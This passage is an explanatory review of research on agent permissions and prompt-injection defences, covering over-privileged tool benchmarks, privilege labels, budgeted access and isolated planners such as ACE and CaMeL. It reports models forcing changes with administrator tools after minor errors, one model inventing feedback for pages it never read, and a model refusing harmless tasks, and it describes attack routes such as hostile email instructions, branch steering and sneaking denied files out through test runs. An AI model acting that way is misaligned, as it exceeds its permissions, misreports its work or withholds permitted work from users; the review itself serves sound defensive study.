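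Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the enrolment scenario, the small model Qwen3-4B tried the adviser's tool, received the error and immediately forced the entry, although two other standard tools were available. Models generally used administrator access or skipped checks at higher rates than they affected more people or systems than the task required. Qwen3.5-397B skipped checks in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered this, but exceeded the required scope in only 13.1%.

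The temporary errors account for most of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark with eight models and also tested the three smallest without the errors. Without errors, two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios, compared with 57% to 63% with errors and the original scoring.

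So the headline figure mostly measures how models react when a tool fails, in an environment where every standard tool fails once. The rates also depend on the setup. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate in the rerun was 12.9%, partly because the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

A designer can remove much of this problem without changing the planner. If a tool fails with a temporary error, the local runtime can retry it before reporting the error. The planner would then receive an error only after repeated failures, which are a better reason to consider another tool.

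### Instructions and training

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to choose the weaker tool. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method to two small models. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This is not very surprising, since enrolling a student is an acceptable request and refusing it would be wrong.

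They then tried an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and, when a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same permission level before using one with more permissions. This helped, but less as failures accumulated.

Their other remedy was to train three small Qwen models further, first on 1,994 worked examples and then on simulated tasks. In the simulated tasks, the reward was 1 for finishing with standard tools, 0.3 for turning to a powerful tool only after trying every standard one, and −1 for doing so earlier. The over-privileged rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use mostly fell by less than 3%, and the largest drop was about 4%.

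The training scenarios were new to the models but followed the benchmark's pattern, in which a standard tool fails on the first call and works on the second. The models may have learned to expect this pattern, which would help less with a tool that is really broken. The instruction is the more relevant remedy for a rented cloud planner.

### Telling the planner how powerful each tool is

Parkinson and colleagues tested a simpler approach, stating each tool's power in its description. The note for a tool that overrides the employee database might read `[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]`, while the note for one that goes through the normal personnel system might read `[Privilege: write, cost 3/10]`. Nothing enforces these scores, so the planner can ignore them.

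They compared no help, the labels, Yang and colleagues' instruction, and both together. For five cloud-hosted models, the results were as follows. "Too early" means that the model used a powerful tool before trying every standard one, and "safely completed" means that it finished without using a powerful tool at all:

| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: both | Safely completed: no help | Safely completed: labels | Safely completed: instruction | Safely completed: both |
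|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

By the original measure, the labels removed at least half of the early choices of powerful tools for four of the five models, but they barely increased the number of safely completed tasks, except for Kimi. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, received an error and used a powerful tool. With the labels, it tried all three standard tools once and then used the same powerful tool, a choice the original measure no longer counts as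 early. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

The labels therefore mostly changed the order in which the models tried their tools. The instruction did more to keep the models away from the powerful tools, but it also nearly gave away the answer by advising them to retry, because every standard tool in this benchmark works on the second try. A fairer test of the principle would omit the advice to retry, or include standard tools that never recover.

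The content of the labels mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes of the same form about response times, no model had a meaningfully lower rate of early choices, and DeepSeek's rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. The exact numbers in the labels mattered less. In a smaller test on two local models, the labels kept most of their effect when 30% of the numbers were random. That is reassuring because people can disagree about how powerful a tool is. An independent rater agreed with the assigned class for 82% of 150 sampled tools.

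An agent that chooses tools safely may still fail to complete the task. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help. For a payroll system, a manager might well prefer that to an agent that forces the change through. Llama's restraint was less useful. With labels, its early choices fell from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its completion rate also fell, from 82.0% to 45.2%, because it called more tools that didn't exist.

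The combination of labels and instruction reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of early choices from 56.6% to 16.2%, while training reduced it from 64.9% to 27.0%. The experiments differ in their details, but a company that can't train its planner doesn't seem to lose much by using labels and an instruction instead. It has to write the labels itself or get them from a source it trusts, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description can also edit its label.

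### Access with a price and a time limit

Labels describe each tool separately. A planner also gets no information about the downsides of its existing access and has no incentive to give any of it up. Three of the four researchers behind the labelling test also propose *elastic least privilege*, which would require the planner to manage access as a limited resource.

An agent would start with a small *baseline* of permissions, such as read access to one code repository. It could request more within an *envelope* set by the owner. Each extra permission would have a time limit and, while the agent held it, would draw on a budget that refills over time. The planner would see the price of each option and could return a permission early to save money. When the time or budget ran out, access would fall back to the baseline. Repeated requests would cost more, and if the need persisted, the system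 would ask the owner whether to enlarge the baseline.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The price would also rise as the agent approached a combination that it must never have. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send things out. The multiplier is

1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

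The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system would always refuse the third. Each property would last for the whole session, even after the permission behind it had ended, because a planner that has read customer records still has them in its context. PORTICO's withdrawal has no equivalent of this persistence.

The idea of pricing access is older than LLM agents. In 2004, a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed risk tokens for intelligence staff, each worth roughly a day's access to one document. Later schemes relied on people wanting to save their tokens. A planner can compare prices at every step without fatigue, but Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it has no inherent reason to save tokens, and they leave open how well the system would work.

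The labelling test gives some reason for caution, since visible costs alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. But those costs had no consequences. Here, an independent service would stop the planner when the budget ran out, even if the planner ignored every cost. The stop could come halfway through a repair, with one module changed and the other not, so the budget would need enough slack for the agent to finish or undo what it had started.

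### Asking too often

When a task needs more access, someone or something has to approve it, and MiniScope asks the user. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with several kinds of user to estimate how often this would happen. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the user was. Finer permissions protect more but also interrupt the user more often. A simulated user who judged each permission individually had to answer four times as many questions when permissions covered single calls instead of scopes.

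Permission prompts can become less useful when they are frequent. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Users may have approved them without reading, or the agent may have nearly always asked for something reasonable. It would be more useful to know how often users approve requests they should have refused, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

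Combining permissions in one prompt can also lead users to grant access the task doesn't need. In the Gmail example, a single prompt covers both sending and deleting messages, so a user who wants the reply sent has a reason to approve both. Separate prompts would be more annoying, but the request to delete messages would look odd enough for the user to notice.

PORTICO avoids most questions to the user because its contract specifies in advance which requests to grant. That suits an agent that works overnight, when a question would stall the task until morning. However, someone has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes. In a test, eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures, so recurring tasks may not need much new writing. Unusual tasks would, because nobody has a template for them.

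The choice between fixed and growing access depends mainly on how predictable the work is. A monthly security review uses the same few operations every time, so a fixed list has little downside and never interrupts anyone. The 21% completion rate with only initial access suggests that a fixed list can't work for an agent that fixes whatever bug comes up, although Santos-Grueiro chose tasks that would strain such a list. For this kind of agent, it is fairly safe to approve changes automatically if a developer can undo them, and asking first is worth the interruption when they can't be undone.

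### When the process behind the interface has wider rights

Limiting what the planner can request doesn't limit what the software carrying out the request can do. A coding assistant might connect to GitHub with a token covering every repository its user can access. With such a token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A filter could hide the rest, but the token would still work for all of them, so a faulty tool or a request that bypassed the filter could use the user's full access.

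In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that six of ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only tools for reading email, but it requested permissions that allowed 50 types of call, including ones that change and delete messages. Scopes covering 32 types would have been enough. Users could not have told from the list of tools that the connector requested permission to delete messages.

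MiniScope has a milder version of the same weakness. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent but attaches them to each approved call, so its security depends on the tool doing only what its documentation describes. The elastic proposal would instead issue a short-lived credential that covers only the current permission, so GitHub would refuse anything else the tool attempted.

On the user's own machine, the gap is easiest to miss in a tool that runs code. In the timeout example, the planner may edit `src/api.py` and run the tests, which execute that file. It could therefore add a line to `src/api.py` that prints the contents of the packaging notes, run the tests, and read the output, if the runtime returns it. The contract permits each of these requests. PORTICO leaves it to the sandbox to prevent this, so the sandbox has to deny the test process the same files that the gatekeeper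 denies the planner.

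## Does a narrower view protect against hostile instructions?

Permissions, contracts and budgets limit what a misled planner can do. A designer can also try to keep strangers from misleading the planner by never showing it text that a stranger could have written.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to book the hotel that Dana recommended by email. An ordinary planner reads the email, finds the hotel's name and books a room. If the email also tells the agent to forward Alice's inbox, the planner may obey. A planner with a limited view sees only Alice's request and writes four steps: find Dana's email, extract the hotel's name, look up the hotel and book a room. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name. The instruction to forward the inbox reaches only this second model, which can't forward anything, and the plan has no forwarding step.

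The second model can still return the wrong name. If text in the email causes it to name a hotel Dana didn't recommend, the runtime will carry out the planned steps for the wrong hotel. Security researchers distinguish *control flow*, the choice and order of steps, from *data flow*, the values that pass between them. Hiding the email from the planner protects control flow but not data flow. PLANTWIN's local extractor has the same weakness because it has to read a file before labeling it.

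Restricting the results that the runtime accepts helps protect against hostile instructions. If it accepts only hotels on the company's approved list, the worst outcome is a room in the wrong approved hotel. This works less well for a bank account number, because any well-formed number would pass.

All of this assumes that Alice's own request is safe. If she pastes Dana's email into it, the planner reads every line.

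### Planning without knowing the tools

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, distrust the tools as well as the data, because a user might install an app with hostile text in its description. In one of their examples, two apps can calculate a taxi fare, and one app's description contains an instruction not to use the other. The planner in IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in isolation, read the descriptions and dropped the legitimate app.

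ACE handles a request in three phases. Take a request to email `file.txt` to a colleague:

1. The planner sees only the request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed, so it invents the ones it needs, here a file reader and an email sender. It then writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python. This is the *abstract plan*.
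2. ACE matches each invented app to an installed one. It discards apps with dissimilar descriptions, and a language model then judges whether each remaining app could do the job. The model judges every pair separately, so one app's description can't argue against another app.
3. ACE runs the plan, with each app in its own container. Apps exchange data only with a trusted orchestrator, which checks that each value has the expected type.

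Before the third phase, ACE checks the plan against information-flow rules. Data can carry labels such as medical, financial or personal, and a value made from several inputs carries all their labels. An app may receive a value only if

labels on the value ⊆ labels the app may see

A plan that reads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data fails this check, so ACE never runs it. A program can also copy a secret without assigning it to another variable, by testing each digit and recording the result. To catch this, ACE adds the labels of a condition to any value the plan sets under that condition.

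ACE's rules are conservative. They give an app's output every label the app may see, so an app cleared for medical and financial data can't pass even a harmless result to an app with lower clearance. Li and colleagues also acknowledge they can't formally guarantee the check, because Python's behaviour is too complicated.

### What ACE's tests leave out

ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which one app's output contains instructions to use another, hostile app. In 2,000 trials of a second benchmark, hostile apps ran three times, each time because the app's description suited the user's request. Li and colleagues don't count these as violations, which is fair in a test of injected instructions. But a hostile app with a convincing description can still get into the plan without any injected instructions, and the containers and information-flow rules then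 have to limit the damage.

The near-perfect results mostly follow from the design, because ACE finishes planning before the hostile text arrives in an app's output. The tests therefore confirm that the software works as intended, but they don't include attacks designed for ACE. They also count an attack as successful only if the hostile app runs, so an output that changed the amount of a payment made through the correct app would count as safe.

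The InjecAgent tests also measured how often ACE used the app that the request called for:

| Models | Matched the expected app | Ran without error after a match | Used the expected app |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

With Claude, ACE failed to match the expected app in a third of cases, because Claude either invented unsuitable apps or rejected good matches. An ordinary planner doesn't have this problem because it reads a list of tools.

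These scores don't show whether the user got a correct answer, because the benchmark only simulates its apps. A third benchmark checks the final result. On it, ACE with GPT-4.1 got 95% of tasks right with a single tool, 80% with 26 tools and 85.7% on questions about a small database. The single-tool and 26-tool tasks only ask the agent to type a word letter by letter. Li and colleagues report no scores for the same models without ACE, so none of these results shows how much the protection reduces performance.

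### Writing the program first

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also plans before any untrusted data arrives, but its planner knows which tools exist. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, CaMeL uses a privileged model to turn the user's request into a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model with no tools handles any step that involves reading untrusted text.

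The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, in the data-label sense of the word. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the records to a policy, which allows or denies the call. For Alice's booking, a policy could refuse to send her card details to an address that came from an email. This covers part of the data-flow gap if someone has written the right policy.

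ACE checks a plan before running it, while CaMeL checks each call as it happens. CaMeL's tracking has a known flaw that can let the interpreter record a value as trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition.

### What CaMeL costs on newer models

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which tested CaMeL with five models in systems where an orchestrator delegates work to several sub-agents. One of CaMeL's designers co-wrote the paper, so the test is not fully independent.

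Giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't fully protect against hostile instructions. Suppose the orchestrator fetches a web page and pastes its text into an instruction for the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the whole instruction as its user's request, including anything hostile on the page. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data separately, and its interpreter is meant to reject any instruction that contains a tool's output.

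The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed. The industrial set has 112 tasks about equipment such as chillers, and the office set has the 97 AgentDojo tasks:

| Model | Industrial: no CaMeL | Industrial: CaMeL | Industrial: multi-CaMeL | Office: no CaMeL | Office: CaMeL | Office: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
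| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the performance loss tends to shrink as models improve. The office results support this fairly well, since multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by 54 points and GPT-5.5's by only 21. The industrial results are less clear, because ordinary CaMeL lowered Fable 5's score more than GPT-4.1's. Fable 5's office scores are also hard to interpret, since it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of three tasks.

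The same experiment included 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so on these figures, protecting it would lower its task success by 21 points without preventing any attacks.

I don't think that settles the matter. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every frontier model. CaMeL's planner can't follow instructions in text it never receives, however they are worded. Whether this protection is worth losing 21 points depends on what the agent can do. The trade-off seems poor for an agent that drafts summaries and much better for one that makes payments.

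All of these tests ran with CaMeL's data policies switched off, so they measure protection against added steps but not against altered values. Turning the policies on could lower task success further by blocking some legitimate calls.

### When the next step is in the email

Most of the failed tasks have a common cause, which is that the planner commits to a program before seeing any results. How much this matters depends on what the planner would have done with them:

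| Alice's request | What the email supplies | Can a fixed plan handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel Dana recommended | A value | Yes, the second model extracts the name |
| Accept Dana's invitation if I'm free, otherwise decline | A choice between known steps | Yes, the plan includes both |
| Do whatever Dana's email asks | The steps themselves | No |

The last request is also the one that a hostile email could exploit most easily. An agent that takes instructions from Dana's email has to decide which ones Alice would want it to follow. Keeping the email from the planner protects it from hostile instructions there, but also prevents it from making that decision.

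Many real tasks are less extreme but fail for the same reason. A tool may return an unexpected result that requires an extra step. An ordinary agent can add that step when needed, but CaMeL can take it only if its planner included it in the original plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe sub-agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program used the wrong data because its planner hadn't written a check for this.

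The planner also has to know what a tool's results will look like, since it writes the code that processes them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A company would have to write these descriptions too, but only once per tool.

A planner can also hide the problem by inventing content. One office task asks the agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. In a published run with multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into its program before any page had loaded, praising one site's clean design and the other's engaging posts. The pages contained little more than a sentence or two each and a hostile instruction. The agent did not follow the instruction, and Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a success. The failure was avoidable, because CaMeL would have let the planner assign both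 the reading and the feedback to the quarantined model. A benchmark that only checks whether the messages were sent would not detect the invented feedback.

Some designs let the planner work one step at a time. Fides, another system from 2025, calls its planner again after each step but hides the tool's output from it. A runtime could also return a label from a short list, such as "invoice", "invitation" or "other", and let the planner continue from there. Hostile text could then affect which label the planner receives but couldn't add a new instruction. PLANTWIN returns results in a similar way.

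### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Fixed plans seem least suited to agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed plans to these agents by having the planner write a program with branches for different situations, such as a cookie notice appearing or the browser already being open. While the program runs, a second model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries about it. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan never ran.

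The paper's headline result is that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks on its own, with at most 15 steps for each. The isolated system completed 62 of these (57%) with five tries at each task, and 31 (28%) with one try. Counting the best of five makes sense if something can recognise the successful try and undo the others, but on a real computer a failed try may already have deleted a file or sent a message.

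The other headline result, an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, has a similar problem. It compares three tries with isolation to what appears to be one try without it. On the 339 tasks that software could check, the small agent completed 60 alone. The isolated system, which also had a frontier model as its planner, completed 51 on its first try and 77 within three.

Foerster and colleagues say the main limitation is dependence on data, but they argue that good prompting makes many tasks less dependent than they look. On one set of 60 tasks, with three tries at each, adding instructions for observing and checking the screen raised the number of tasks completed from 11 to 35.

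Foerster and colleagues' system also shows how false data can misdirect a fixed plan. If the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement that resembles a notice can get the agent to click on it. They call this *branch steering*, because the attacker causes the program to take an existing branch at the wrong time without adding a step. They tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, and found attacks that got past both. It is hard to write a policy for these clicks because the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is on the screen.

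### What a planner with a narrow view may overlook

Limiting what a component sees can also stop it from noticing that a task is harmful. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied computer-use agents on tasks whose instructions sound harmless but lead to harm, for example because an email turns out to be a scam. In one experiment, GPT-5 planned the work and delegated it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which operated the screen. The 80 tasks had all ended in harm in at least one of three earlier runs. Ding and colleagues allowed 20 steps per task and varied how many went into each subtask:

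| Steps per subtask | Planning turns | Tasks the planner refused | Tasks the operator refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

A planner that delegates everything at once has to write out the whole job, such as logging in to a bank and transferring the money, which may look suspicious. If it delegates two steps at a time, it writes instructions such as "type the user name", which look the same in a harmful task as in a harmless one. With larger subtasks, the planner also sometimes rewrote a harmful step or stopped before an irreversible one, and the refusal counts don't include these cases.

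The effect is probably real, but nearly all of it appears in the last row, and the planner still let 65 of the 80 tasks through. Stating the whole task helps a model detect harm but doesn't make the model a dependable safeguard.

In a second test, Ding and colleagues examined the operator, Claude, on 43 tasks that it had consistently refused when working alone but not when working under GPT-5. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the full list of GPT-5's subtasks instead. Claude could see every step and the screen, but the list did not convey the purpose that had made the situation look wrong. Choosing tasks on which Claude had done well alone and badly under GPT-5 exaggerates the difference somewhat.

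A remote planner with a limited view has the opposite gap, because it receives the user's request but not the contents of the files and emails. Ding and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so their results bear on it only indirectly. Still, recognising harm often requires knowing both the purpose of a request and its circumstances. "Install the update attached to the IT department's email" is a reasonable request, and if the email is a trap, only the sender's address or the attached script would show it. A planner that receives only the description "email with one attachment" can't detect the trap.

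This loss may be small for now, because models with a full view also miss most of these traps, but it would be larger for a newer model that notices more of them. Working alone with a view of the whole screen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73% of the benchmark's 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 48%.

Designs that plan in advance have an advantage here because the planner has to state the whole job at once, as in the last row of the table, and a person or a local model can read the plan before anything runs. A local reviewer could also compare the plan with the actual email, which the remote planner can't do. A small local model may be worse than a frontier model at spotting a scam, so the runtime should probably ask a person before risky steps such as running an attachment.

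### Which limit for which threat

Keeping hostile text from the planner does not necessarily keep private data from the provider, although the planner sees less in both cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same hosted model as planner and quarantined reader, so Dana's email still goes to the cloud even though the planner never sees it. CaMeL protects Alice from a curious provider only if the quarantined reader runs in her local environment.

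Foerster and colleagues suggest this split, with a proprietary planner and an open model that reads the screen locally. Their results for the local model are fairly encouraging. On 60 tasks with five tries each, the system completed 65.0% with a 7-billion-parameter screen-reading model and 68.3% with Claude in that role. The small model had already completed these tasks on its own, so harder ones might show a larger gap.

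| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The planner never reads untrusted text | Hostile text adding steps to the plan | False values and misleading branches |
| Only local software reads private data | The provider receiving the contents | Hostile text misleading the local software |
| Information-flow rules | Labelled data reaching an app or person without clearance | False values that satisfy the rules |
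| Tool permissions enforced at run time | Steps outside the permitted set, whatever caused them | Misuse of permitted steps |
| Review of the whole plan | Harm that the plan or request makes visible | Harm that only the contents reveal, unless the reviewer can read them |

In Alice's hotel booking, the first two limits would keep a stranger from getting the inbox and the provider from seeing the email. Neither would ensure that she gets a room in the hotel Dana recommended. The simplest protection against booking the wrong hotel is to show her the hotel's name before the runtime pays.
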